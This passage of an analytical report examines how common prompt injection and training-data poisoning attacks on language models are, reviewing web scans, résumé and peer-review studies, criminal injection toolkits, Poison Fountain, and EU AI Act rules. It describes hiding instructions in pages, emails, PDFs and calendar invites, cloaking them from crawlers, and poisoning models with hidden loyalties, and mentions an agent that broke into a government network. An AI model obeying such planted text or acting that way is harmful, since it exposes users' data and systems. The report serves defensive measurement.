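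They also state that the EU's AI Act has no specific requirement for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is misleading, because Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampered models and inputs designed to cause errors. But it doesn't prescribe a particular test, and the Act's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2027 at the earliest.

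HIPAA requires hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient records. This includes risks from an assistant that can read those records, even without a rule written for language models. A general chatbot that staff adopt on their own may never go through a medical device review.

None of these studies or reports documents a deliberate attack on a medical language model that harmed a patient. Bettelheim describes two incidents, neither of them an attack on patients. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network.

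The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that no attack has caused harm. Hauke and colleagues cite an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real medical consultations, which found potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases without any attack. If a planted instruction led to a wrong prescription, doctors could easily mistake it for an ordinary model error.

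## How often attacks are seen today

Published figures on attack frequency measure at least four different quantities, and a high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for the others.

| Quantity | In the hospital example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attempts | Someone puts an instruction for AI models on a web page | Search an archive of the web |
| Attempts that reach a model | The assistant opens the page, so the instruction enters its input | Monitor the input of models in use |
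| Attempts that succeed | The assistant follows the instruction | Compare its actions with the user's request |
| Attempts that cause harm | A patient's record goes to a stranger | Investigate the consequences |

The numbers don't have to shrink from one row to the next. A thousand planted pages that no agent opens produce no attempts on a model, while one popular page can produce thousands. Suppose that N pages contain an instruction, models read each page v times on average and follow the instruction with probability p, and a share h of those successes do harm. The expected number of harmful events is then

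N × v × p × h

Researchers have measured N for part of the web and p for one simple task. No one seems to have published measurements of v or h for the open web.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Tutorials and news articles also contain these phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling similar ones in groups and checking the rest individually. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 Common Crawl matches as prompt injections. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

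Results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet servers directly, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers found these extra cases by searching for the phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures give a rate.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that customers supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other users' posts. Only a small minority of these injections were therefore added by outsiders to someone else's page.

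Fifty-four templates, or basic wordings, account for 95% of the combined total. The most common is an instruction to return random numbers. Another is an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, which appears on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the dataset. A single company or software package may have put it on all of them, so the number of people planting instructions could be far smaller than the number of hosts.

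About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Most of these were in response headers, the technical information a server sends before the page, and others were in code comments or metadata. Many of the rest were in the page itself but hidden, for example by making the text the same colour as the background. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 injections.

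These counts are minimums. The search looked only for known phrases, mostly in English, and did not check images. It would also miss attacks that don't sound like commands, such as the false payment details that AutoDojo wrote in the style of a bill. A site can also evade the search by showing the instruction only to particular AI agents and sending Common Crawl a clean page.

### What the instructions are for

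Khodayari and colleagues assigned each injection one or more purposes, so the rows overlap:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
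| Steal secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

A typical bot detector is a request that any AI filling in a form include a particular word in its answer. The promotional group includes 48 attempts to help a job candidate pass automated screening.

Much of the disruption is probably self-defence, although the researchers classify it as offensive. Of the 2,042 hosts in the dataset, 1,864 had disruptive text and 1,795 had protective text, so at least 1,617 had both, or 87% of those with disruptive text. The main targets were scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, and site owners who don't want their pages copied have an obvious reason to feed scrapers junk text.

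The total of 15,387 "attacks" would mislead a hospital, because less than 0.1% of them were attempts at data theft, the danger that EchoLeak demonstrated. Another 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

### How often models followed them

To estimate the success rate, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of the injections. They gave each model every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in all, and checked by hand whether the model followed the planted instruction.

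| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all formats, the models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate of any group, at 8%. Two closed commercial models followed the instruction in 0.6% of their trials and warned about it in 25.1%. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

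The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Trials with HTML and raw responses failed when long pages exceeded some models' input limits. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so failures don't explain most of the gap. The plain-text rate may even be too low. Converting a page to text normally discards headers and code comments, so some of the instructions probably never reached the model.

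These trials measured how well ordinary injections from the web work. Most of the people who wrote those injections had probably never tested them against a model. A determined attacker would use the most effective text available, as the adaptive attacks on published defences did. The models in the trials also had no tools, so following an injected instruction meant something like answering in German. The trials don't show how often an agent would follow an injection to send data or delete files.

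### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several Common Crawl archives, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its staff first searched for well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then assessed the intent of each match and whether it fit the page's subject, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles that explained prompt injection.

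The genuine cases included pranks, such as a hidden request to change the assistant's tone, and notes asking AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. Some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. One site had an injection meant to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several contained instructions to delete the user's files. Google considered the file-deletion attempts unlikely to work and found few signs of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

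Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32%, but Google didn't publish the counts. The same percentage could describe very different changes:

| November | February | Rise | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 8 | About 8 |
| 2,500 | 3,300 | 800 | About 76 |

The standard error is the typical size of chance variation. For the difference between two counts, it is √(first count + second count) if cases arise independently. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, while the same percentage rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. But injections don't arise independently. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one host had 1,262 copies of a single template, so one new site could produce a large increase.

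Readers would also need the number of pages in each archive, because a larger crawl would find more malicious cases even if they were no more common. With that and the number of separate sites, they could tell whether malicious instructions had become more common or the crawler had reached different pages. The published figure means only that Google's method detected 32% more malicious cases in February than in November. SecurityWeek reported it as a 32% increase in "malicious prompt injection attempts", which is a broader claim than detections in an archive can support.

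Khodayari and colleagues also looked for change by checking older copies of their Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection, so about a third had gained one since. These figures don't show whether the total grew, because the researchers didn't count pages that had lost an injection before October 2025. Turnover may be considerable, since about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January 2026.

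Both scans miss most social media because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google is planning a separate study of these sites. Anyone with an account can post there, so outsiders could account for a much larger share of injections than on the rest of the web.

### Criminal attempts

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its monitoring of web traffic in March 2026. Several had a clear financial motive. One page promoted an imitation of a betting site, another was designed to make an AI agent buy running shoes, and two related sites contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

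The most elaborate case, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer that the advertisement had already passed its checks. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an AI advertising reviewer in real use.

Of all the attacks Unit 42 detected, 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised payments. Unit 42's article gives two figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the chart's total to 99.5% instead of 95.5%. Unit 42 didn't publish the number of detections, so these percentages can't be converted to counts.

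Its severity ratings also depend on what the attacker intended, regardless of whether the attempt could work. A hidden line telling AI models to delete their database is rated "critical" even if no system that reads the page has a database to delete.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, reports ten verified injections on live sites, including attempts to commit fraud and steal software passwords. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint took the reuse of templates on several sites as a sign of organised tools. But the most common templates in Khodayari and colleagues' data were requests for stories and random numbers, so shared wording could also mean that site owners copy one another.

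### Attempts that reach a model

Security companies that screen their customers' AI traffic can count attempts that reach a model, or would have without the screening. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. The share in March must therefore have been about 0.2%, which gives the increase a base that Google's figure lacks.

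Check Point Research interprets the rise as growth in indirect injection, because text planted in documents tends to be longer than text a person types. Length is only a rough sign of where an input came from. The rise could also reflect a new group of customers, a more sensitive detector or companies testing their own defences. At a rate below 1%, even a few false alarms per thousand harmless prompts would make up a large part of the total.

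People who attack chatbots also seem to want different things from people who plant text on websites. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* reports that Lakera, a security firm owned by Check Point, examined a month of customer traffic from late 2025 and found that the most common aim of attacks was to extract the system prompt. Only nine of the 15,387 injections in the web study were meant to do this. A count of one kind of attack therefore can't substitute for a count of the other.

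Email is harder for outsiders to study because no public archive contains it. ITPro reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse an AI filter, but such tricks had not yet worked consistently.

### What incident databases count

The 7,714 incidents in OWASP's collection came from public vulnerability databases, according to Invicti, and only 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vulnerability record describes a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it, so the total is not a count of successful attacks. EchoLeak, for example, has such a record but no known victims.

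Real attacks can also leave no record. If an assistant follows a planted instruction while working as designed, there may be no specific flaw to register. A company that discovers the attack may keep it private. In OWASP's data, misinformation ranked near the top of the incident record, although practitioners had voted it near the bottom. A false answer can come from a planted document or an ordinary model error, and a short incident report may not show which.

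The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm instead of software flaws, so it is closer to the last row of the table. Harm can be included only if someone notices it, links it to AI and makes it public. Cases like the unauthorised release of Cline meet these conditions because many outsiders could examine the evidence, but a single leaked patient record probably would not.

### The "340%" increase

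Many articles state that prompt injection attacks have risen by 340%, which would mean 4.4 times as many as before. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, attributes the figure to a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit. Kelly describes the underlying data as "industry threat intelligence" from late 2025.

The figure doesn't appear in the press release from CIS (2026) or in CIS's summary of its *Prompt Injections* (2026). The summary cites public reporting that attackers are testing prompt injection, but gives no count or growth rate. Kelly also credits CIS with the finding that two-thirds of successful attacks go unnoticed for more than 72 hours, but neither page includes it.

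Other companies use the same number differently:

- ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* attributes it to the company OrcaRouter, as a year-on-year rise in attacks.
- AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* describes it as a surge in 2026, although Kelly's version relies on data from 2025.
- AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* lists it as a finding from its own analysis of more than 10,000 incidents.

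Several independent studies are unlikely to have all arrived at exactly 340%. The companies probably copied the number from one another or from a common source, but no original dataset or method has turned up. Even if the rise was real, a security company could have recorded it just by growing from 100 customers to 440, with each customer facing as many attacks as before.

### Why poisoning is harder to count

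A prompt injection has to be readable when the model receives it, so researchers can search for its wording. Poisoned training data, however, may contain nothing suspicious. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison looked like technical documentation, and a false medical claim looks like any other sentence about medicine. To confirm a poisoning attack, an investigator would have to find the text and show that a developer trained on it, that it changed the model, and that someone intended the change.

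Outsiders can rarely get past the first step, because most leading developers don't publish their training data. For example, the Pravda network's pages are in Common Crawl, but researchers couldn't determine whether any model had learned from them. The page of crawler-trapping nonsense got one step further because it is in FineWeb, a dataset that developers use, but nobody has linked it to a change in a model.

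Counts of attacks also depend on the unit, since the same attack could be counted as a thousand poisoned documents, one model trained on them or a million people who use that model. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth in OWASP's 2026 list, but that ranking is based mainly on votes and isn't an estimate of frequency.

The absence of confirmed cases does place some limit on how common poisoning could be. Suppose that n backdoored models are in use and that each has an independent chance d of being discovered and publicly confirmed. The chance of seeing no confirmed case is

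(1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance that a given backdoored model becomes a confirmed case, is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten such models would produce no confirmed cases, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 would produce none. If d is 0.1%, the chance of no confirmed cases among 100 models is about 90%. The true value of d is unknown and depends on the attack. Users would quickly notice if a popular model produced gibberish after a common word, so attacks of that kind are probably very rare. For a backdoor triggered by one company's name, d could be close to zero, so the lack of confirmed cases is almost no evidence that such attacks are rare.

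## Why wider deployment is expected to bring more attacks

Google and several security companies expect attacks on language models to become more common as more organisations use them. Their argument can be written as a product of four factors:

successful attacks = deployments × share exposed to untrusted text × attempts per exposed deployment × success rate

A deployment is one installation of a model for a particular job, such as the hospital's assistant. A deployment is exposed if it reads text that outsiders can write. An attempt counts when the attacker's text reaches the model. More deployments mean more successful attacks only if the other factors don't fall enough to cancel the growth.

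### A worked case with invented numbers

All the figures in this table are invented, and each row covers one year.

| Case | Deployments | Share exposed | Attempts per exposed deployment | Success rate | Total attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50% | 20 | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten times the deployments, a fifth of the success rate | 100,000 | 50% | 20 | 0.4% | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |
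| The same, but with more exposure and more attempts | 100,000 | 80% | 40 | 0.4% | 3,200,000 | 12,800 |
| Ten times the deployments, a twentieth of the success rate | 100,000 | 50% | 20 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the second row, successful attacks double because attempts rise tenfold while the share that succeed falls to a fifth. The average number of successful attacks per deployment falls from 0.2 to 0.04 a year. A hospital could therefore see a fifth as many successful attacks on its assistant while a national agency counted twice as many overall.

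A fivefold fall in the attack success rate is realistic, at least on benchmarks. In the AutoDojo tests, attacks on a newer undefended model succeeded about a sixth as often as attacks on one from 2024.

The factors also affect one another. If attacks rarely succeed, some attackers will give up and others will send more. Attempts through planted web pages can increase without new attackers, because the same page produces more attempts as more agents read it.

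### Google's forecast

When Google published its scan of the web in April 2026, it based its forecast on what attackers gain and what they pay. In simple terms, an attack is worth trying if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Google's explanation for the low sophistication of past attacks is that injection seemed exotic and difficult, and that a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects this to change because more capable systems are more valuable targets and attackers are using AI agents to automate their own work. Google therefore expects attempts to grow in both scale and sophistication "in the near future".

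Greater capability can raise or lower p. An attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted instruction and then completes the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that the model follows the instruction falls from 50% to 10%, while the chance that it then completes the task rises from 10% to 90%. p would rise from 5% to 9%, even though the model had become much harder to fool.

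The forecast is plausible but hard to test because it has no number or date. The 32% rise that Google cites in support is weak evidence without the underlying counts.

### Adoption and access

Figures on adoption outside healthcare are patchy. According to Newser's *Frustrated Job Seekers Are Trying to Manipulate AI* (2025), the World Economic Forum estimates that about 90% of employers use AI to evaluate résumés. That figure is second-hand and may include older software that doesn't use a language model.

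The evidence from scientific peer review is better. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. A decision like that can raise the share of papers that a model reads to 100% in a single year.

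Banning LLMs doesn't always stop people from using them either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to those papers had broken its rules on using LLMs.

No one seems to have measured how much access agents have across organisations. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes organisations giving agents more access to confidential information and business software, but offers no figures. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) attributes the constantly changing threat to the combination of more automation and more kinds of content. Both accounts fit how companies sell agents, since an assistant that can't read incoming email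 or open files is of little use in an office. The share of exposed deployments is therefore more likely to rise than fall, unless designers separate an agent's ability to read content from its ability to act.

The evidence on what attacks are worth to criminals is also indirect. The Cline case shows how much a single agent can put at risk, but its payload was harmless, so the case doesn't show how much criminals could earn.

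### Criminal tools

Criminals have begun to sell software for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which the security company published in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that start at about $150 a month. The tools generate four kinds of bait:

- **Emails** contain hidden text in the same colour as the background.
- **PDF files** look like ordinary contracts but include an instruction to send spreadsheets to the attacker. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing malicious in one sample.
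- **Calendar invitations** carry the instruction in what looks like a meeting agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read it.
- **Web pages and advertisements** hide the instruction in places such as an image's text description.

Advertisements loaded by scripts didn't reach the training archive that Graf and colleagues studied, but an agent that opens a page in a browser may load them. An attacker could therefore use such an advertisement for prompt injection even if it wouldn't work for data poisoning.

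A subscription makes each attempt cheap. If an attacker pays $150 a month for a tool and sends 10,000 emails a month, the tool costs 1.5 cents per email. If one email in 10,000 leads to a theft, that theft has to bring in only $150 to cover the subscription. The email volume and success rate are invented, and the calculation excludes the cost of sending the emails and selling the stolen data.

Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would read the instruction in one of the PDF files, because of its position in the file. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not how many people have bought the tools or whether the tools work.

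Planting a false claim can take even less effort. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through web search, not training, despite the post's title. The invented contest was also a data void, meaning a topic with little other information online.

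Attackers can also cut their costs by using AI themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift in May 2026 towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. The security company Sophos found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their toolkits, although offers to hire specialists had increased since January. The rate at which costs are falling is therefore uncertain.

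### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants want an interview, and adding a hidden line to a résumé takes almost no effort. The head of the captioning company InnoCaption found a concealed prompt in an application for a legal and compliance job, according to Srivastava (2026) in *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*.

The best data on how often résumés contain prompt injections come from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The detector looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as tiny or background-coloured words, then used a language model to judge whether the text was hidden by accident or to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

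In the data that goes back to 2019, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect it fell because applicants became more afraid of getting caught, but they didn't test this. In hireEZ's applicant-matching product, the estimated number of manipulated résumés kept rising because applications increased faster than the share fell.

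These results support only part of the frequency argument. More applications brought more attempts in total, but the share of applicants who tried fell by almost half from its peak. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article about the same study, says the trend is "accelerating quickly", which doesn't fit the drop in the share.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden material such as lists of skills, with no instruction to a model. Applicants were already hiding such material in 2019 to fool keyword searches. The study's percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction. Much of what the study counts as prompt injection is therefore an older trick now used on language models.

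The true figure could be higher or lower than 1%, which Zhang and colleagues call a conservative lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were false alarms. They also checked 100 résumés that had passed two detectors and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 3%, which would be larger than the measured rate.

The figure is far higher in a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, where 41% of US job seekers admitted to using prompt injections or hidden text (Fortune, 2025). The survey counted people while the study counted documents, so someone who tried the trick in one of 50 applications would count fully in the survey but add only one résumé in 50 to the study. This difference is unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap by itself, and respondents may also have understood the question more broadly.

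### Hidden text in scientific papers

Authors want reviewers to recommend their papers, and some hide instructions to AI reviewers in the text. In July 2025, Lin found 18 such papers on a public preprint site. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions had nearly identical wording, so authors probably copied them from one another.

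One author defended hiding instructions in a paper as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could use any harmless instruction that reveals AI use, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. Journals could set such traps, for example by hiding a request to use an unusual character in the review. A scan that counts every hidden instruction as an attack would then include the journals' traps.

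The 18 papers are a minimum because an author could include the instruction in the version for reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin's searches of four other preprint sites found nothing.

Experiments cited by Lin raised average AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but they were done in 2024. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

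ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt at prompt injection, but authors can influence an AI reviewer without it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A scanner would find nothing in such a paper, so a ban on hidden text could reduce recorded attacks while manipulation continues in another form.

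### Fraud and promotion in online commerce

In commerce, attackers usually want money. The scammers behind the "military glasses" advertisement would have had no reason to hide instructions in it if only humans reviewed advertisements. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42 documented 22 distinct techniques on live websites. This shows that attackers are experimenting, but not that any of the techniques made money.

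Ordinary businesses have a similar motive. Google found one elaborate injected instruction that promoted a company and seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation program. If such programs include injections as a standard feature, website owners could plant them without knowing how prompt injection works.

### Poison Fountain and protest

Some people poison data because they want AI models to fail. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to a nearly endless supply of faulty training data. Owners can hide these links in their pages so that crawlers collect the data. The data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

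On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous insider told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. The insider argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

Landymore doubts whether many website owners will join and whether the data will get past AI companies' filters. Filters used for open datasets gave mixed results when tested on text from a service of this kind. The poison may also need to make up a larger share of the data than a backdoor would, because it is meant to lower quality generally.

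Protesters target search results too. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, though the number of active poisoners could be much smaller. It also reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Google's cost-benefit reasoning fits these attackers less well, because they don't need to steal anything and better security may not discourage them. Wider deployment could also create more of them, if more people come to resent AI at work or online. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that a poisoned model would affect everyone who relies on it, not only the company that built it.

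### Why poisoning becomes more valuable with use

An attacker usually has to get an injection in front of each target, but a poisoned dataset or model can reach every product that developers later build on it. If D deployments use the poisoned model, the attacker's expected gain is roughly

q × D × v − C

where q is the chance that the poisoning works, v is the average value of reaching one deployment and C is the total cost of the attack.

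Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack costs $10,000, works 1% of the time and is worth $50 per deployment if it succeeds. With 10,000 deployments, the expected return is $5,000, so the attacker loses money. With 100,000 deployments, the expected return is $50,000, so the attack is profitable even though its cost and chance of success haven't changed.

Wider deployment doesn't have to make poisoning harder, because planting a document takes the same work whether a thousand people or a billion will use the model. Larger training sets also seem to make simple backdoors only slightly harder to plant, though they would make it harder to plant behaviours that depend on the poisoned share of the data.

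Wider deployment could also multiply the harm from poisoning without any increase in the number of attacks. If developers build ten times as many products on one backdoored model, ten times as many organisations are exposed to a single attack.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers the most extreme version of this concern, in which an attacker gives advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and then uses their help to seize power. Forethought presents the paper as a rough research note, and poisoning experiments so far have planted far simpler behaviours. But the incentive follows from the formula, because v is enormous if the systems have enough influence.

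Wider deployment also gives defenders a reason to spend more. A developer that removes poisoning from a model protects every product built on it, but each hospital and vendor has to secure its own assistant against prompt injection.

### Why attacks may not become more common

Criminals have easier ways to make money. An attack on an AI system has to earn more than the attacker's best alternative, not merely cover its own cost:

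p × V − c > profit from the best other attack

Proofpoint's researchers suggest that most criminals haven't changed their methods because deceiving people still works very well. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful in May. Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a larger number, which makes this assessment more credible.

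But attackers don't always have to choose between the two kinds of attack. One phishing email can contain a visible message for the employee and a hidden one for the employee's AI assistant. Once a tool can add the hidden text automatically, including it takes almost no extra effort, so even a small chance of success could make it worthwhile.

Better models could also cut the success rate of attacks faster than deployments grow. In the last row of the invented table, the success rate falls twentyfold while deployments grow tenfold, so the number of successful attacks halves. Attempts could then collapse as well, because attackers who want money have no reason to continue if p × V drops below c.

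This is a strong argument for well-maintained systems, but an average success rate can hide the weak ones. Suppose that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against 90% of deployments and 5% of the time against the other 10%, which run older or smaller models. If all deployments receive the same number of attempts, the weaker tenth accounts for about 85% of successful attacks. An attacker who can identify those deployments will concentrate on them. Improving the best models therefore reduces the total number of successful attacks only if organisations also replace their old models.

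Safer design can lower several factors at once. A hospital could stop its assistant from sending anything outside the hospital, or let a model read letters without giving it access to tools. But such limits remove functions people want, and competition may lead vendors to leave them out.

Finally, recorded attacks can rise because more people are looking for them. Zhang and colleagues tested existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. Zhang and colleagues had selected those 100 using their own detectors, so the comparison favours their detectors. Still, a recruiter who switched from PromptGuard to one of the new detectors could record up to twenty times as many attacks even if applicants' behaviour had not changed.

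None of these arguments rules out more attempts, but together they make it quite possible that successful attacks, or serious harm, will stay flat or fall while attempts rise.

### The legal duty to resist attacks

Law could lower the success rate of attacks by requiring companies to protect their systems. The main EU rule is Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article names data poisoning but not prompt injection, which this general duty still appears to cover.

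The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Screening job applicants, assessing credit | 2 December 2027 |
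| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review's examples do not include AI systems that review scientific papers or check advertisements, so Article 15 may never protect some of the systems that people are already trying to manipulate.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

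Critics disagree about what is wrong with the rules. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and want to connect its legal terms more closely to machine-learning research. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment delayed them without fixing them. Meanwhile, employers and hospitals can keep adding AI systems for another one to two years before the duty applies.
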